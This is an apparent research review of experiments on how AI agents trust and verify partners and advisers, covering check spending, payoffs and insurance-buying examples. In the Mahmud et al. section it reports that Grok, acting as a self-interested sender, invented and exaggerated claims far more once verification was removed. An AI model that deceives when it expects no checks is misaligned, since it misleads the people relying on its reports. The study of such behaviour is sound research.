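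Seven of the scenarios had a close counterpart in which Sonnet could buy an explicit audit. Sonnet made the same choice in all seven scenarios and bought the audit in all seven counterparts. Its choices reflected the value of information when an option was labeled as a check, but not when the information came from ordinary work.

The mistakes also did not come mainly from misjudging how reliable a partner was. In 24 specialized scenarios, Chu and Huang told the models the exact probabilities. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors and made five new ones. Telling the insurance buyer's agent the correct share of advice that is wrong may therefore not be enough, and a program should also compare the costs.

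*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much less a model spends on checks as it gets to know a partner. In the experiment, four agents are locked in a room and each sees one arithmetic puzzle. They escape if one of them volunteers the correct four-part password, but an agent who volunteers a wrong one dies. If nobody volunteers in a round, one agent dies at random. Each agent starts with four coins and can spend one to see another agent's puzzle and solve it itself. Copies of the model under test controlled three agents, and a script controlled the fourth. As a baseline, Chen used the same model without memory of earlier games, so that a naturally cautious model would not look distrustful.

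When the scripted partner was always right, four of the six models learned to check much less:

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with a reliable partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

After a partner made errors, the models resumed some of their checks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed them mostly or increasingly at the partner who had failed, while the two Claude models checked the whole team more evenly after a single failure. Two failures in a row had a stronger effect than two failures several games apart. When a partner failed in the first two games, 57% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's checks went to that partner, compared with 24% when the failures came in games one and five. The total number of checks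 was almost the same in both cases.

Simple Beta updating ignores the order of failures, and a forgetting factor would give more weight to the later one in game five, but the models did the opposite. Chen suggests that the models carry a short account of each partner from game to game, and that two failures close together make that account clearer. The averages exaggerate the difference somewhat because, when the failures are spread out, they include three games played before the second failure.

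Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most and finished last in all six versions of the game, while GPT-5.1 checked least and finished first in all six. In the versions with failures, 99% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. But delay is fatal in the game and one check costs a quarter of an agent's money, so this ranking may not hold for an insurance purchase that can wait a week. The partner's reliability also mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned almost as much as GPT-5.1 with a reliable partner, but fell to second from last when the partner failed twice. The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

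The partners in these two experiments were mostly error-prone rather than deceptive. Only a few of Chu and Huang's scenarios involved contracts or strategic communication, and nobody paid Chen's scripted partner to mislead. An error-prone partner does not make more mistakes when it expects fewer checks, or save them for a valuable occasion, so the results provide little evidence about advisers on commission. Dropping most checks after a few good games is sensible with an error-prone partner, but it could make a model an easy target for an adviser on commission.

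### Checking a partner who gains by misleading

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closer to the commission case because its experiment includes paid checks and a self-interested speaker. In its game, a sender describes 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and gains if the receiver overrates some of them. The receiver can pay to verify half of the attributes, only a few at a time, and then estimates them all. The sender loses points if a definitive check contradicts a claim. Both sides know these rules, so the receiver does not have to discover the sender's motive.

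Five models played both roles against one another. These are the receivers' average results in the 12-attribute version:

| Receiver | Accuracy score | Spent on checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

The receivers were almost equally accurate, so nearly all the difference in their payoffs came from what they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini spent almost four times as much as GPT-5-mini and learned no more. Weighted by importance, GPT-5-mini also rejected truthful claims about 22% of the attributes, and Grok about 12%.

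Mahmud and colleagues then gave Grok a short guide based on the most successful receivers. The guide stated how often those receivers had checked each kind of claim and capped spending at 25% above their average. In the 24-attribute version, Grok spent 19% less on checks and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy. The gains were much smaller with 12 attributes.

When Mahmud and colleagues removed every means of verification, Grok, as the sender, invented and exaggerated far more. GPT-5-mini, as the receiver, became more suspicious but less accurate.

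### Whether AI models trust too much

When an experiment let AI models buy checks at a stated price, they more often bought too many than too few, even when the sender was known to gain by misleading them. The best model in Chu and Huang's test rarely made either mistake. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that AI models overtrust.

The models trusted too much when they had to infer the danger from the other side's offers. Untrained buyers paid a profit-trained seller more than their own limit, and the GPT-5.1 customers in Erlei and Meub's simulated markets looked at prices without working out what those prices gave sellers an incentive to do. The models did better when the motive was explicit, as with the finance chief. A shopper's agent will often have to infer the motive, because few product descriptions mention who earns what.

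Whether it is worse for an agent to check too much or too little depends on the price of a check. In the insurance example, an agent that checks everything at 100 a time wastes at most 100 per recommendation, while one that follows everything can lose 500 more than necessary. If a check costs 300, the first agent wastes at most 300 and the second can lose 360 more than necessary. An owner can tolerate an agent that checks too much when checks are cheap, but should set a spending limit when they are expensive.

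No experiment described here gave a model the choice to follow, check or refuse a recommendation from an adviser who was paid by commission and whose rate of false recommendations the experimenter had set. Until someone runs that test on a given model, its owner can provide much of what the models in these experiments lacked by telling it what the seller earns from each option, giving it access to the original documents, and having a program decide whether a check is worth its price.
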